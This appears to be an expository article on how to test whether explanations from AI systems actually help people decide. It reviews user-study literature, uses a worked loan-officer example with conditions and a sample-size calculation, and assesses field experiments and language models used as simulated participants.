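| Papers found | 1,655 | 18,254 |
| What the search required | A mention of explainable AI and a word such as "understandable" or "trustworthy" | Terms for explainable AI |
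| Papers that qualified | 73 (4.4%) | 128 (0.7%) |
| What qualified | A user study that evaluated explanations from an AI system | Any kind of human study of the method |

The first count comes from *Identifying XAI User Needs* (Kim, Maathuis and colleagues, 2024), which searched five databases in November 2023 for user studies to analyse. The 1,655 papers could include many that never proposed an explanation, so 4.4% is not the share of explanation methods that researchers have tested.

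The second count, from Suh and colleagues, is probably too low, partly because their search left out "user study", a very common term. They also found that 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) covers 85 papers with user studies, of which 28 measured trust and only nine measured how well people performed together with the AI. Of the 22 more recent experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Neither count shows how many researchers tested explanations with the intended users on the real task, but that number must be smaller.

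Researchers also tend to measure things other than what users care about. The 73 studies in the financial review evaluated 30 qualities of explanations, but only one study evaluated whether people could act on them. The ability to act on an explanation came up repeatedly when the reviewers interviewed ten people involved with AI systems at two financial companies. An engineer described claim investigators who understood an explanation and replied, "okay, but what do you want me to do with this?"

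### Designing a sound test

Suppose a bank wants to know whether feature attributions help its loan officers with borderline applications. It should first name the decision, such as whether to approve the loan, refuse it or ask for more documents, and estimate what each kind of mistake costs.

Sometimes the task is to communicate a decision rather than make one. Workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) had to tell customers about refusals made by an AI system. One said of the customers, "they're asking me." A test of explanations for these workers should measure whether customers understand the refusal and know what to do next.

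The bank can then check whether an explanation could add anything to what its officers already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a way to calculate this after a pilot in which people decide without explanations. When applied to two earlier studies, the method suggested that most explanations for classifying the sentiment of reviews added almost nothing to what people could see for themselves. Explanations for detecting deception added more, and they had improved people's decisions. The researchers already knew both results, so the method still needs testing on new studies. The method might have saved the fraud analysts some time, since the model seemed to pick up the same signals as they did.

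The participants should be loan officers working under their usual time pressure and targets. The bank could compare four conditions.

| What officers see | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The application only | How well they decide without AI |
| The application and the score | Whether the score helps |
| The same, with a placebo explanation | Whether any extra information on the screen changes what they do |
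| The same, with the real explanation | Whether its content helps |

Testing whether explanations help requires a condition in which people see the AI system's predictions without explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels better with an AI system that explained its predictions than without the system. The study had no condition with predictions alone, so the explanations may not have contributed to the improvement.

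The test should use past applications with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong. This is difficult for loans, because a bank knows whether approved customers repaid but not whether refused applicants would have. The proportion of model mistakes should stay as close as possible to the real one, even though adding more would save time, because officers who see mistakes constantly may become more suspicious than they are at work.

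The bank should report agreement and error recovery separately, along with the cost of mistakes and the time taken. To measure learning, it could then have officers judge new applications without the AI. Ratings are still worth collecting, because staff may refuse to use something they find annoying.

If the bank has only a few officers, it can randomly assign applications, rather than officers, to conditions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists this design and another in which people switch between conditions in a random order. However, an officer who learns from explanations may use that knowledge on later applications shown without explanations, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are.

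*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, meets some of these standards but not others. Its 48 participants made decisions without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus explanations of how fair those recommendations were. The researchers balanced the order of the three conditions, and the design can separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI. But they recruited participants online and simulated the explanations with a random number generator, so the results are weak evidence about parole boards using a real system.

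### How many people a test needs

Suppose officers replace 30% of the AI's wrong answers with the right one, and the bank wants to detect a rise to 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of wrong AI answers needed in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

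The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With *p*₁ = 0.30 and *p*₂ = 0.45, this gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 160.

That would mean 160 people in each group if everyone saw one wrong answer. Showing each person several wrong answers reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who catches one mistake is more likely to catch another. If each person sees *m* wrong answers and the correlation between one person's responses is *r*, the total number of responses needed must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The table assumes *r* = 0.2, which a pilot study could check.

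| Wrong AI answers each person sees | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 160 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 10 | 45 |
| 20 | 39 |

Detecting this rise reliably takes at least 32 people per group, however many mistakes each person sees, so a study with 20 per group is too small. Real error rates also make the work longer, because if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, each officer would have to review about 80 applications to see four mistakes.

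In Cohen and colleagues' experiments with visual puzzles and logic questions, each group had 20 people, and each person saw about four wrong answers. On the same assumptions, a study of this size has only about a 35% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%, so an explanation may still be useful even if the study finds no significant difference.

A significant result from such a small study can also overstate the benefit. The difference must be at least about 19 points to be significant, so a real improvement of 15 points would reach significance only if chance inflated the measured difference. In the logic experiment, language-model explanations raised recovery by 20 points compared with the answer alone, and a larger study might well find a smaller benefit.

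*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 693 people gave 7,455 answers about whether texts came from a human or an AI. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants and between texts, so it did not treat one person's answers as independent. The bank would also need more people if it compared several explanations, because each extra comparison is another chance of a false result.

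### Tests in live work

Even professionals reviewing past cases know that their mistakes won't cost any customer money. A field experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing which people get help while they do their jobs. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes one at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, that covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Some workers supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats, while the others handled all their chats themselves.

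The experiment tested the agent, not explanations, and field experiments on explanations appear to be very rare. But a company could use the same design to give a random half of the supervisors explanations of the agent's replies, then compare how many bad replies each half corrected. The company would also have to consider how it pays the supervisors. Alibaba paid its workers by the number of chats, including those the agent handled, and people paid this way have a reason not to spend time reading explanations. A laboratory study that paid only for accuracy would not capture this incentive.

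A field experiment can also harm customers if an explanation leads workers to accept bad answers. Companies should test explanations on past cases first and stop the field experiment if mistakes increase.

### Replacing people with simulated users

Some researchers hope to save time and money by using language models in place of human users. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) found that seven models reproduced most of the conclusions of one study on counterfactual and causal explanations.

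In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tried this with 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies. They measured how closely the order of the conditions based on the models' responses matched the order based on people's responses, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

| What the human study measured | Average agreement across 14 models |
|---|---|
| Interest in watching a recommended film | 0.76 |
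| Learning from explanations | 0.71 |
| Accuracy with AI advice | 0.67 |
| Willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 |
| Improving a model with the help of explanations | 0.57 |

These averages make the models look better than they are, because three of the studies (on learning, AI advice and improving a model) had only three conditions to rank. A random order would score 0.5 or higher half the time. The models did beat chance in the learning study, where eight of the 14 matched the human order exactly and random guessing would have produced two or three matches. Newer models did not always do better. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus both scored −0.5 in the study on improving a model, which means their rankings were closer to the reverse of the human order than to the human order itself.

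The models also classified short biographies so well without advice that explanations could do little to improve their accuracy. This is a serious problem for testing reliance, because explanations often fail when people overlook a mistake or don't bother to read. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) notes that earlier simulations of human participants had produced answers that were too accurate. A test using a model that reads everything in its prompt would not show that most people never open the sources.

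Simulated users may also represent some people worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who used an AI agent, and concluded that the simulated users were unreliable substitutes. Running thousands more simulations would give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves, but the model could still behave differently from people.

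Simulated users seem more suitable for preparing a study. In *UXAgent* (2025), five researchers examined data from 60 simulated users of a shopping website. They thought the simulated users behaved unlike real people but still found the data very helpful for improving a study's design. UnexpectedParrots uses simulated participants to find questions that different groups might interpret differently. *ConSim* (2025) uses them to compare many explanations cheaply and choose which to test with people. Kenny and colleagues also recommend using them to supplement user testing, not replace it.

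The bank could use simulated loan officers to find confusing wording or discard an explanation that even an attentive reader cannot follow. It would still need its own officers to test whether the remaining explanations help them notice a bad score on a busy afternoon.
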